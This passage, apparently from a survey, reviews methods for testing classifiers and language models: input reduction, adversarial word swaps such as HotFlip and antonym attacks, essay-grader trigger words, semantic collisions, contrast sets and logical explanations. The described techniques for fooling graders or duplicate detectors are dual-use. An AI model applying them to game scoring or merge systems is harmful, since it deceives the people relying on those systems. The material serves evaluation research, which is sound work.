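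RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, was vulnerable on 34.5% of questions, compared with 54.7% for BERT. On the questions where the attack broke RoBERTa, a new search against BERT also succeeded 90.7% of the time. But the altered questions found with RoBERTa worked unchanged on BERT in only 17.5% of cases.

### Replacing the content of an image

For images, Jacobsen and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance, and they found a way to produce it without any search. They trained an invertible network, in which every layer can be run backwards. An ordinary classifier discards information as it computes the logits, the raw class scores, from an image. An invertible one turns the image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, from which it can reconstruct the image exactly. The first few numbers, z_s, are the logits. The rest, z_n, don't affect the classification. For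 784-pixel images of digits and ten classes, z_n would contain 774 numbers.

To make a new image, they take z_s from one picture and z_n from another, and run the network F backwards:

x_new = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n)

The resulting image looks like the second picture but has exactly the same logits as the first. On ImageNet, the probabilities of all 1,000 classes stay the same, which is a much stronger condition than keeping the top answer. A user could give almost any picture the output of another.

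The invertible design is unusual, but the network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to those of the standard networks VGG19 and ResNet18. Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked ResNet152, which is not invertible. They started from one picture and used gradients to change its pixels over 3,000 steps, minimising the average squared difference between its logits and those of another picture. The logits matched only approximately, but the altered pictures again kept their original content.

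The problem here is that pictures of obviously different things get the same scores. Some inputs must share an output whenever a network reduces a picture to 1,000 numbers, and a good classifier should give all pandas similar scores. However, z_s and z_n from two different pictures might never occur together in a real photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined images would follow the distribution of the data only if the two parts were statistically independent. Most of the combined images look close to natural ones, though some have coloured blotches. The method therefore shows what the classifier ignores, but doesn't estimate how often this causes errors on ordinary photographs.

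### Why cross-entropy training allows it

Cross-entropy training rewards a network for giving the right label a high probability, and it doesn't matter which features the network uses. Jacobsen and colleagues express this with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. Since an invertible network loses nothing, the information about the label y in the image splits into two terms:

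I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The second term is the information z_n adds about the label once z_s is known. Training increases the first term. Once the logits determine the label on the training data, the second term is zero and the first can't increase further. But z_n may still contain enough information to identify the class by itself, because it can duplicate information in z_s. The classifier ignores the copy in z_n, so an attacker can change it without changing the classifier's answer.

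On MNIST, a second classifier trained only on the numbers that the first classifier ignored had a test error of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% using the first classifier's logits.

A geometric example shows how a model can ignore something relevant without losing accuracy. The task is to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in 100 dimensions. A classifier that ignores the last coordinate and computes distance from the centre using the other 99 can still get every test point right, because one coordinate rarely contributes much to the distance. But if we increase only the last coordinate of a point on the small sphere until the point reaches the large one, the classifier still gives its original answer, which is now wrong.

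Jacobsen and colleagues then added a single pixel, whose position revealed the digit, to each MNIST training image and left it out of the test images. An ordinary ResNet made no errors in training but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits. The invertible network misclassified 57.1%. Both had relied on the pixel and learned too little about the digits' shapes.

To fix this, they changed the loss to also penalise any information about the class that remains in z_n. The invertible network's error without the pixel fell to 34.7%. On ordinary MNIST, moving z_n towards that of another digit now changed the handwriting style but not the digit. These results support their explanation, but the new loss only partly solves the problem, since the network still misclassifies over a third of the images without the pixel.

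### Small changes that matter

The image attacks described so far have no perturbation budget. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for changes small enough to fit the budgets of ordinary adversarial attacks. Given an MNIST digit, their program shifts, rotates and rescales training images of other digits to find the one that lines up best with it, then copies some of the differences into the original. They assumed that most models would give the same answer after such a small change, so the program doesn't query a classifier.

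Forty people labeled the results. When the program could change a limited number of pixels by any amount, it altered 26 pixels on average and changed the digit people saw in 55% of cases. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.3, it changed the digit people saw in 21% of cases. Classifiers trained to resist perturbations of the second kind agreed with the human label on fewer than 5% of these successful images. The classifiers had learned to ignore any change of that size, a trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues studied further.

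A tiny edit can change the right answer for inputs other than digits. In *Analysis of Robustness of a Large Game Corpus* (2025), the inputs are video game levels, and removing one key can make a solvable level impossible. A classifier that predicts whether a level is solvable should change its answer after that edit, but a test that requires the same answer for all similar levels would count the change as an error.

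*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a way to search for image invariances without gradients. The search changes a photograph's appearance as much as possible while keeping one unit of the network equally active. It worked on a ResNet50 trained to be robust.

### Contrast sets

People can also write the altered inputs by hand. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that change the right answer. In most cases, the experts were the people who had built the datasets. The edited versions of one example form its contrast set. For a dataset that asks whether a sentence is true of two pictures, an expert might change "two chow dogs" to "three chow dogs", or replace one of the pictures.

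Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets. They report accuracy on the edited examples and consistency, which is the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right.

| Dataset | Task | Original score | Score after edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an opinion for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
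| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

In almost every IMDb pair that BERT didn't get fully right, it gave both reviews the same label. Each set pairs an original review with one edited review, and there are only two labels, so a model that gets exactly one of them right has given both the same label. BERT's error rates, 6.2% on originals and 15.8% on edits, add up to almost all of the 22.2% of pairs that it didn't get fully right, so hardly any pair can have had two errors.

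Models behave the same way on the grammar task. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions of a sentence right only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser mostly relies on the words before the phrase and ignores what the phrase contains.

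The greater difficulty of the edited examples explains only part of the drop in the models' scores. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples written by colleagues. Their own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets, because an adversarial perturbation doesn't change the right answer. The attack by Welbl and colleagues is much closer to contrast sets, since it also changes the right answer. It differs mainly in how edits are chosen. Experts write contrast sets without looking at a model's output, so that the test isn't biased for or against any particular model, whereas the attack searches for the edit the model handles worst.

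This means the two kinds of result can't be compared directly. Suppose a model wrongly kept its answer on one altered question in 1,000. A contrast set with one edit per question would catch the error on about 0.1% of questions, while a search through 1,000 independent edits per question would succeed on about 63%. An attack's success rate therefore measures how often a bad edit exists, while a contrast set gives a better idea of how the model handles a typical edit.

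Contrast sets also take longer to make. Most edits took one to three minutes, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples, and the grammar examples took 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues doubt that programs can do this work, because changing an example's correct answer usually requires a program that can already perform the task. Welbl and colleagues make questions unanswerable, so they don't need to work out a new answer. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (2020) describes another way to automate contrast sets, by applying linguistic rules to sentence pairs.

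### Later attacks on text

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) replaced words with antonyms, whereas TextFooler uses synonyms. In one pair of questions, they changed "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" BERT still classified it as a duplicate of a question about the difference, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%. On MultiNLI, the attack succeeded on 57.5% of examples for BERT and 55.9% for RoBERTa.

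Replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always change the correct label, but these success rates are calculated as if it did. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" entails that we should have some outdoor activities, and it still does if "great" is replaced with "bad". They reduced the problem by allowing only one swap per example and leaving out sentence pairs labelled neutral, but the rates probably still include some cases where the model was right to keep its answer.

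Antonyms also cover only some of the possible changes in meaning. *Gradient-Based Word Substitution for Obstinate Adversarial Examples Generation in Language Models* (2023) finds substitutions using gradients instead of hand-written antonym rules. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) uses gradients to write a text that is unrelated to the original but that a model still judges equivalent. If a website uses such a model to merge duplicate posts, an attacker could get an unrelated post merged with someone else's.

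Automatic essay graders can be tested without anyone having to decide on a new correct score. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), two experienced raters compared altered essays with the originals and said only whether the score should change, and in which direction. They agreed perfectly on all but one of the tests for undersensitivity, and often commented that they could no longer understand the altered essay.

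More recently, researchers have asked language models to write the edits. *iFlip* (2026) does this for classifiers of film reviews, news articles and SNLI pairs, giving the language model feedback after each attempt. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground, and the goal is a hypothesis that the classifier labels a contradiction. The first attempt only changed "outside" to "outdoors", and the classifier kept its answer, neutral. The second described a man cleaning a carpet indoors, and the classifier changed its answer to contradiction. The third added a man making designs on the dirt outside, and the answer returned to neutral. That answer is defensible, because the two men could be different people. So an edit that fails to change a classifier's answer may be a bad edit, even when a capable language model wrote it.

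Programming tasks make the check easier because a computer can run the result. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited coding prompts for six leading models of the time and ran the resulting programs against the tests for the original task. When they changed a quantifier so that the prompt asked for something different, only 54% of the programs reflected the change. When they removed 90% of the prompt, 85% of the programs still passed the original tests. The first result is clearer evidence of undersensitivity, since the models had the complete new instructions. In the second, the remaining tenth may have been enough to recognise a familiar exercise, though a model could also have asked for the missing part.

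## Choosing between the searches: how they are related and what each misses

Input reduction and adversarial perturbation can each miss failures that the other exposes, as two deliberately useless classifiers show. A constant classifier calls every film review positive. It would appear perfectly robust under adversarial attack because no perturbation can change its answer, but input reduction would remove almost the whole review with the answer unchanged. A memorising classifier gives the right label to the exact reviews it has stored, and the opposite label if a single character differs. Input reduction would stop at the first deletion and reveal nothing odd, but an adversarial attack would succeed with any typo.

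| | Input reduction | Adversarial perturbation | Meaning-changing search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The model's answer | The right answer | The model's answer |
| Varied | How much of the input is left | Details, within a budget | Whatever determines the right answer |
| What a person must judge | Whether the remnant still supports the answer | Whether the right answer really stayed the same | Whether the new input makes sense and needs a different answer |
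| Least access needed | Answers only | Answers only, but gradients find more | Probabilities, or none for hand-written edits |
| Cost | One forward and one backward pass per deletion | From one gradient step to thousands of queries | Up to 7,680 runs per question in the largest search by Welbl and colleagues |
| A success shows | The model can give this answer without the deleted parts | An irrelevant change can alter the answer | The model misses a difference that matters |
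| An empty search shows | No deletion the search tried kept the answer | This attack found nothing within this budget | No edit the search tried kept the answer |

### One estimate, read from both ends

When they use gradients, input reduction and word-swapping attacks begin with the same calculation. Let f be the model's confidence in its answer and L = −log f the loss. If a program replaces a word's embedding e with another embedding e′, the estimated change in the loss is

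ΔL ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e = (e − e′) · (∂f/∂e) / f

HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, makes the swap that maximizes this number. Deleting a word amounts to setting e′ to zero, which leaves e · (∂f/∂e) / f, the importance score from input reduction divided by the confidence. The confidence is the same for every word, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the confidence is 0.8 and three words have importance scores of 0.40, 0.02 and −0.08. Deleting them should change the loss by 0.5, 0.025 and −0.1. Input reduction deletes the third word, and an attack that could delete words would start with the first.

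The researchers knew the searches were related. Feng and colleagues refer readers to the HotFlip paper for the derivation of their score, and Welbl and colleagues took their beam search from Feng and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues list both HotFlip and input reduction as adversarial attacks in their toolkit, because reduced inputs are usually nonsensical but still get confident predictions.

Both searches rely on this estimate, so they can fail together. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) tests both on a model altered so that its gradients favour stopwords. Input reduction then left more stopwords in the reduced inputs, and HotFlip needed more swaps to cause an error because it ranked stopwords as the most important words. If neither search finds a problem, a misleading gradient may be the reason, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is sound.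 Deleting each word in turn and rerunning the model is slower but doesn't depend on the gradient.

### Sufficient reasons and flipping sets

There is also an exact logical relation between the sets of features that are enough to keep a model's answer and the sets that are enough to change it. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the model's answer, whatever values the other features take. A flipping set is a minimal set of features that can change the answer while the others stay fixed.

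A model that computes (a and b) or c outputs "true" when a, b and c are all true. This output has two sufficient reasons, {a, b} and {c}. Changing the variables in only one of them leaves the output the same, because the other still holds. The flipping sets are therefore {a, c} and {b, c}, which each include a variable from both reasons.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that the sufficient reasons and the flipping sets determine each other. A hitting set of a collection contains at least one member of every set in it. The flipping sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the flipping sets. For example, if the sufficient reasons are {a, b} and {c}, a set that hits both must contain c and either a or b, so the flipping sets are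 {a, c} and {b, c}. The minimal sets that hit both of those are {c} and {a, b}, which are the original sufficient reasons.

The proof relies on older work on diagnosing faulty systems. If a sufficient reason and a flipping set had no feature in common, we could change the flipping set while leaving the sufficient reason alone. The answer would then have to both change and stay the same, which is impossible. Conversely, if a set contains at least one feature from every flipping set, the features outside it contain no complete flipping set. Changing those features therefore can't alter the answer, so the set is sufficient.

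It follows that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some flipping set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. It also means that a program can use attacks to find explanations. For the example above it could run like this:

1. Guess that no feature needs to be fixed. An attack makes all three false and flips the answer. Restoring b doesn't flip it back, so the program records the flipping set {a, c}.
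2. Fix the smallest set that hits {a, c}, say {a}. An attack makes b and c false, which gives {b, c}.
3. Fix the smallest set that hits both, which is {c}. No attack can succeed now, so {c} is a sufficient reason, and none is smaller.

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) applies this method to text classifiers. Its attacks change as few words as possible, because there are fewer ways to hit a small flipping set, which narrows the search more.

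*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) frees one feature at a time, like the verifier-based searches for sufficient subsets, but tests each step by searching for an adversarial example. The result depends on the order in which features are tried. For (a and b) or c, with all three true, trying a, then b, then c leaves {c} fixed, while starting with c leaves {a, b} fixed. The method works only if the search finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, because an ordinary attack could miss one and free a feature that should have stayed fixed.

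Huang and Marques-Silva also proved that the relation holds within a perturbation budget. In their example, the answer is 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The input is (1, 1, 1). If the changes may add up to at most 1, only x₁ can flip the answer, so x₁ alone is a sufficient reason. With no limit, a large enough change to any one of the three flips the answer, so the only sufficient reason is all three together.

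*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) had already proved a version that isn't tied to one input. A guarantee is a set of feature values that forces a given answer whatever the other features are, and a counterexample is a set that rules that answer out. Every guarantee must contradict every counterexample on at least one feature, since otherwise some input would satisfy both. The paper demonstrates this on a network that tells 5s from 6s in black-and-white images, letting only a patch of 20 pixels vary in one picture of a 5. There were 20 guarantees of a single pixel each, so the only counterexample had to set all 20 pixels, and the resulting picture was classified as a 6. The patch was that small because the number of guarantees and counterexamples can grow exponentially and each check is NP-hard.

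These theorems don't depend on which answer is right, so they hold for a perfect classifier as well as for a bad one. A flip may even be correct, as when someone redraws a 5 as a 6. The theorems therefore connect the two kinds of search, but we can't use them to determine whether an oversensitive model will also be undersensitive.

### Why masking breaks the relation

The theorem requires a sufficient reason to work for every value of the other features, but masking tries only one value. Suppose a model adds the brightness of two pixels and answers "bright" if the total is at least 1.2. Both pixels are at 1, and masking sets a pixel to the average, 0.5. With either pixel masked, the total is 1.5, so each pixel alone looks sufficient. But turning either one black lowers the total to 1 and flips the answer, so the only real sufficient reason is both pixels together. The subset found by masking,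 {pixel 1}, and the flipping set {pixel 2} don't overlap, which the theorem rules out for real sufficient reasons.

Deletion has the same problem. If "did" were a sufficient reason for "Colorado Springs experiments" in the Tesla example, the model would give that answer to every question with "did" in the same place, including "When did Astor invest in Tesla?" A model that does reasonably well on SQuAD would presumably answer 1899. The model can give its original answer without the deleted words, but other words could still change the answer.

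### Essay graders that fail both ways

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested whether the two failures occur together in three graders trained on school essays, one of them based on BERT. They used eight essay questions and about 100 essays per question.

To find undersensitivity, they ranked the words by integrated gradients and deleted those that contributed least. This method adds up gradients along a path from an empty essay to the real one, so that the words' contributions sum to the score. Deleting 40% of the words changed one grader's scores by less than 1%. In one case, they kept only the 40% of an essay's words that contributed most and shuffled them. The three graders gave the original essay 25, 16 and 4 points out of 30, and the shuffled words 26, 15 and 5.

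To test for oversensitivity, they searched for a few trigger words that would shift the score of any essay. They used the same first-order estimate as HotFlip, averaged over a batch of essays. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one question raised every score from one grader, by half the scale on average. In the detailed results, three-word triggers raised between 41% and 100% of scores, depending on the grader and the question. These results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which reports score changes in about 95% of essays.

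Their two human raters wanted nearly all the damaged essays to lose marks, and those with trigger words to lose a few.

Singla and colleagues attribute the undersensitivity to graders that behave as if an essay were an unordered bag of words, a few of which decide the score. Removing or reordering the other words then hardly changes the score, and the shuffling results support this explanation well. They attribute the oversensitivity to biases in the training essays, where some words happen to occur mostly with particular scores. The evidence for this is less clear, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the most harmful trigger words are strongly or weakly associated with the scores they affect.

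The two failures also needed separate detectors. A classifier based on the words' contributions recognised essays with triggers 94.3% of the time, because trigger words had about three times the usual contribution. The detector for shuffled and meaningless essays used a language model to flag improbable text.

The two failures don't always occur together. Carter and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial perturbations still confidently classified tiny, meaningless subsets of pixels.

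### Whether a failure carries over to another model

If the searches reveal a flaw in a dataset or in neural networks in general, an input found on one model should also make other models behave unreasonably. Results on this vary widely.

| What the search found | Found on | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced SNLI hypotheses | BiMPM, a recurrent network | Decomposable Attention, a different design | Same answer for 81.3% |
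| Trigger words for essays | A grader for one essay question | The same kind of grader for another question | About 80% carried over |
| 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images | A ResNet18 | Another ResNet18, a VGG16, a ResNet20 | 25.8%, 27.5% and 29.2% correct |
| Altered SQuAD2.0 questions | RoBERTa | BERT | 17.5% carried over |

Part of the spread comes from how the researchers counted. On SNLI, the second model only had to choose the same one of three labels. Feng and colleagues took 50 reduced inputs from each class, so a model that always gave one label would have matched a third of the time. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so chance is 10%. Welbl and colleagues set the hardest condition, since BERT's probability for the old answer had to rise, so BERT may have kept its answer on many more questions than they counted.

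Chance doesn't explain the whole gap, though. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect transfer is 100, the SNLI result is about 72 and the CIFAR-10 results are between 18 and 21. The SNLI figure rests on only 150 inputs, but its uncertainty is a few points, much smaller than the gap of roughly 50 points.

Shared patterns in the data are a more likely explanation for SNLI. Its hypotheses contain clues that let a model guess the label without seeing the premise. If "sleeping" usually marks a contradiction, any model trained on the dataset can learn that, and a remnant made of such a word will get the same label from most of them. Feng and colleagues mention these clues but mainly blame models' inability to express uncertainty. I think the clues explain the transfer result better, because poor uncertainty estimates alone don't explain why two different models would predict the same wrong label.

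On CIFAR-10, a second ResNet18 did no better than a VGG16, so the design of the network can't be the main obstacle. Carter and colleagues conclude that the images contain many different patterns that predict the class, and that each network relies on its own selection. They support this by training new networks on the pixel subsets alone. A ResNet20 trained that way reached 92.49% on the corresponding test subsets, compared with 92.52% with full images, and subsets found with one design could also train another. However, the search chose the pixels according to the first network's prediction, so their positions, as well as their colours, may reveal the class.

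How closely a search fits its input to one model probably also affects how well that input transfers to other models. A short hypothesis has few possible remnants and a trigger has to work on many essays at once, which leaves little room for a close fit. A pixel search has more room because it chooses from an enormous number of subsets, as does the question search, which tries up to several thousand altered questions to find one that exploits RoBERTa's weaknesses. Jia and Liang's distractors follow the same pattern, since AddSent's lightly selected sentences transfer better than AddAny's heavily tuned word strings. However, these studies differ in many other ways, and none of them varied the size of the search while keeping the rest the same.

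A low transfer rate doesn't show that the second model is robust. A new search on BERT found replacement names that made it fail on about nine in ten of the questions where RoBERTa was vulnerable, so the two models shared many vulnerable questions, though mostly with different names. Failures saved from an older model are therefore a poor test for a new one, and the search has to be run again.

### Which search to use

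Input reduction is a good first test of whether a model uses a particular part of its input, such as the team name in a question. The greedy version takes little compute and may expose the problem at the first deletion. If the reduced question arguably has no right answer, the next test is to ask the complete question with a different name in the same place. If the model keeps its answer in both tests, it is much harder to argue that its behavior is reasonable.

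If the concern is that someone will tamper with inputs, adversarial perturbation is the right search, with full access to the model if possible. Input reduction doesn't test for this, because it doesn't search for changes that alter the model's answer. For images, a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack is a sensible minimum. For text, people need time to read the altered sentences, since a high success rate may only mean that the attack changed their meaning.

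Searching for changes in meaning suits a system that must notice when the facts change, such as one that answers questions about contracts. Entity swaps are a better first choice than part-of-speech swaps because far more of the resulting questions make sense. Hand-written contrast sets are better than any of the searches for estimating how often the system will go wrong in ordinary use, because the searches return the worst case they can find.

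The choice of search may depend on the tester's access to the model. If a service returns only answers, ddmin can still shorten an input, and a tester can try swaps by hand. The search by Welbl and colleagues needs probabilities, and HotFlip needs gradients. Someone who has gradients but suspects they are misleading should repeat part of the search with exact deletions.

A tester who needs a guarantee about a single input should look for a sufficient reason in the logical sense, using a verifier instead of an attack. At present this is practical only for fairly small networks. To compare two models, the tester should run the same search separately on each, with the same number of candidates, and have people check the results without knowing which model each came from.

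## Checking that the behaviour is unreasonable and finding its cause

An input that a search returns is only a candidate example of unreasonable behaviour, because the search doesn't establish what the right answer is. Someone still has to judge whether what remains of a reduced input supports the model's answer.

### Asking people

Feng and colleagues applied input reduction to 200 examples from each of SQuAD, SNLI and VQA, all of which the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. The model gave the same correct answers on both.

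In a second test, they randomly deleted words from each original until it was as short as the reduced version. Workers saw the original and both short versions, and chose the short one they preferred. If input reduction keeps the words that matter, workers should choose its version much more often.

| Task | People, original inputs | People, reduced inputs | Chose the reduced version over the random one |
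|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

The SQuAD result is the clearest, with human accuracy falling by 49 points. On SNLI, the result varied by label. People did worse than chance on reduced entailment pairs, but almost as well as before on neutral ones. The neutral result is weak evidence either way, because people had trouble with the original pairs too. Confused workers may also have chosen "neutral" because the reduced hypothesis said too little, and been marked correct. That tendency would explain the very low score on entailment. People still got 60.60% of the reduced contradictions right, so many of them probably do support the model's answer. For example, "sleeping" still contradicts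 a premise about a man adjusting dials.

The preferences were close to even on most tasks. With 200 independent choices, chance would typically move the result by about 3.5 points, so the SQuAD figure could be due to chance. The VQA figure is too far from even for that explanation, and workers on that task had some reason to prefer the reduced questions.

Carter and colleagues ran a smaller test on images, using 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that their networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They kept 5%, 30% or 50% of the pixels in each picture, as ranked by backward selection. Four volunteers named the class of every picture, starting with the 5% versions because the larger versions contain the same pixels and would have revealed the answers.

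The volunteers' accuracy averaged 19.2% with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on whole images. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped people do better than chance with 5% of the pixels, since blue sky points to an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. Four people is a very small sample, but their accuracy was so far below the networks' that this matters little. A more serious flaw is that nobody classified random subsets of the same size, so the test can't separate the effect of which pixels the search kept from the effect of having so few.

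### Bug detectors that still report a deleted bug

For some tasks, a program can check whether the model's behaviour is unreasonable. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied networks that predict whether C or C++ code contains a security bug. They used delta debugging to shrink programs that a network had correctly flagged, deleting code as long as the network still predicted a bug. They then checked whether the remaining code still contained the bug, mainly with Infer, a tool that finds bugs by analysing code without running it.

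To keep the test fair, the reduction accepted a deletion only if the shorter program still compiled and contained either the original bug or no bug. In one example, a program copies 11 characters into a space for 10. The reduction removed the copying statement, and a network with an F1 score of 97 still classified the program as buggy.

The usual measure here is recall, the share of buggy programs that the network flags. Suneja and colleagues added signal-aware recall, which counts a flagged program only if its reduced version still contains the bug. They tested three kinds of network on two synthetic datasets and one from real projects.

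| Dataset | Recall | Signal-aware recall |
|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (synthetic) | 95.4–99.7% | 58.4–62.7% |
| Juliet (synthetic) | 98.6–99.9% | 76–77% |
| GitHub projects | 54.9–69.8% | 46.2–60.8% |

These figures are upper limits on how often the networks respond to the bug itself. Delta debugging doesn't always find the smallest program, and a smaller one might have lost the bug. It couldn't shorten about one program in seven on Juliet and GitHub, mostly because of compilation failures, so those programs kept their bugs whether or not the networks were responding to them.

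The networks scored highest on the synthetic dataset, s-bAbI, but only about 62% of the programs they correctly flagged there still contained the bug after reduction, compared with about 85% on GitHub. The method needs a reliable bug checker, and Suneja and colleagues admit that a perfect one would make the networks unnecessary. The checker they used, Infer, suited these datasets unusually well.

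### The objection that reduced inputs are unfamiliar

The one-word question "did" lies outside the training distribution (the range of inputs a model learned from) if the model was trained on whole questions, as does a photograph with 95% of its pixels masked if the model was trained on intact photographs. A model's answers to such inputs may therefore reveal little about how it behaves in normal use.

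In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average value. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5% on the masked ones, but the same kind of network trained from scratch on masked photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, so the first network must have failed largely because the pictures were unfamiliar.

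They criticised a common test of heatmaps, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far accuracy falls. Input reduction instead looks for an answer that stays the same as parts of the input are removed. The unfamiliarity of the remaining fragment does not by itself explain an unchanged answer well, but it does make the model's confidence hard to interpret.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a stronger argument. They point out that with a single trained model, a change in confidence must come from the change in input, because nothing else changed. But the model did not learn how to respond to fragments during training. Its response may come from its random initial weights or from settings its designers chose, whereas people expect an explanation to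 show what the model learned from data. They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always produces the same input, a lone mask symbol, which never appeared in training. Every importance score therefore depends on an output that the training data did not shape.

If a model's starting values determine its answers to fragments, two models should often give different answers to the same fragment. They did on the CIFAR-10 pixel subsets, even when the models differed only in their starting values, but they mostly gave the same answers on the reduced SNLI hypotheses. The objection is therefore much stronger for the pixel subsets.

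Hase and colleagues also tried to make fragments familiar to the models by adding, for each training example, a copy with the same label but with 50% to 95% of the words hidden at random. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. They then searched for the words that best preserve each model's confidence and measured how far confidence fell when only those words remained. They averaged this drop over several lengths from 5% to 50% of the text. The table gives the average drop for their best search, in percentage points. A negative number means confidence rose.

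| Dataset | Fall in confidence, ordinary training | Fall in confidence, training with fragments |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| BoolQ | −1.17 | −3.52 |
| FEVER | −2.04 | −3.66 |
| MultiRC | −10.17 | −9.77 |
| Evidence Inference | −20.76 | −20.33 |

On SNLI, unfamiliarity with fragments seems to explain much of why a few words were enough, since they were no longer enough after the model was trained on fragments. On the other four datasets, this training made almost no difference. Those tasks pair a question or claim with a document, and the search removed words only from the document, so it is closer to measuring how much evidence a model needs than to Feng and colleagues' test. The training also rewards a model for guessing the original label from a fragment, so it can't show that high confidence in the guess is justified.

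The method of removing words also matters. Deleting words, as input reduction does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on short film reviews by up to 4.72 points more than leaving them in place and blocking the model's attention to them.

Another reply to the objection is that users do type incomplete questions, as Feng and colleagues note, so a model should be able to handle them. A reduction also starts close to ordinary text. "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is one word away from a real question, and the model had already gone wrong on it. Requiring code to compile keeps reduced programs closer to normal ones, but the shortened copying program still contains an endless loop, `for (;;)`, and the line `(data);`, which few programmers would write.

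The best evidence about normal use comes from Carter and colleagues, who compared the sufficient input subsets of images that a network classified correctly with those of images it misclassified. The subsets were smaller for misclassified images at every confidence threshold, both on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on versions with added noise or blur. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should have made their subsets larger. So a measurement on masked images predicts errors on whole ones.

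### Training new networks on the subsets

Carter and colleagues also replied more directly by training new networks on only the chosen pixels, which made the masked images the training distribution. They kept 5% of each CIFAR-10 image and 10% of each ImageNet image.

| Network | Whole images | Chosen pixels only | Random pixels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
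| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.17% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.69% | 92.60% | 53.66% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.21% | 71.37% | 64.53% |

They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset, and don't just happen to make one network confident. The new networks show that the subsets contain enough information to predict the label, but some of that information may come from the search rather than the picture.

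This problem is called label leakage. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines a method as leaking if learning which features it selected changes the probability of a label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and a program masks the object. A new network can still get every answer right from the position of the mask.

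They then measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 only on masks from eight heatmap methods, as black-and-white patterns with no colours from the picture. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for whole images. The position of pixels can therefore reveal a great deal, although this figure doesn't apply directly to backward selection, which is a different method.

Carter and colleagues chose the pixels that supported the network's predicted class, so that the true label of a misclassified image couldn't influence the choice. But *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a method guided by the predicted class can still reveal that class and leave out features that count against it. On CIFAR-10, the predicted class is right more than nine times in ten, so revealing it usually reveals the true label too.

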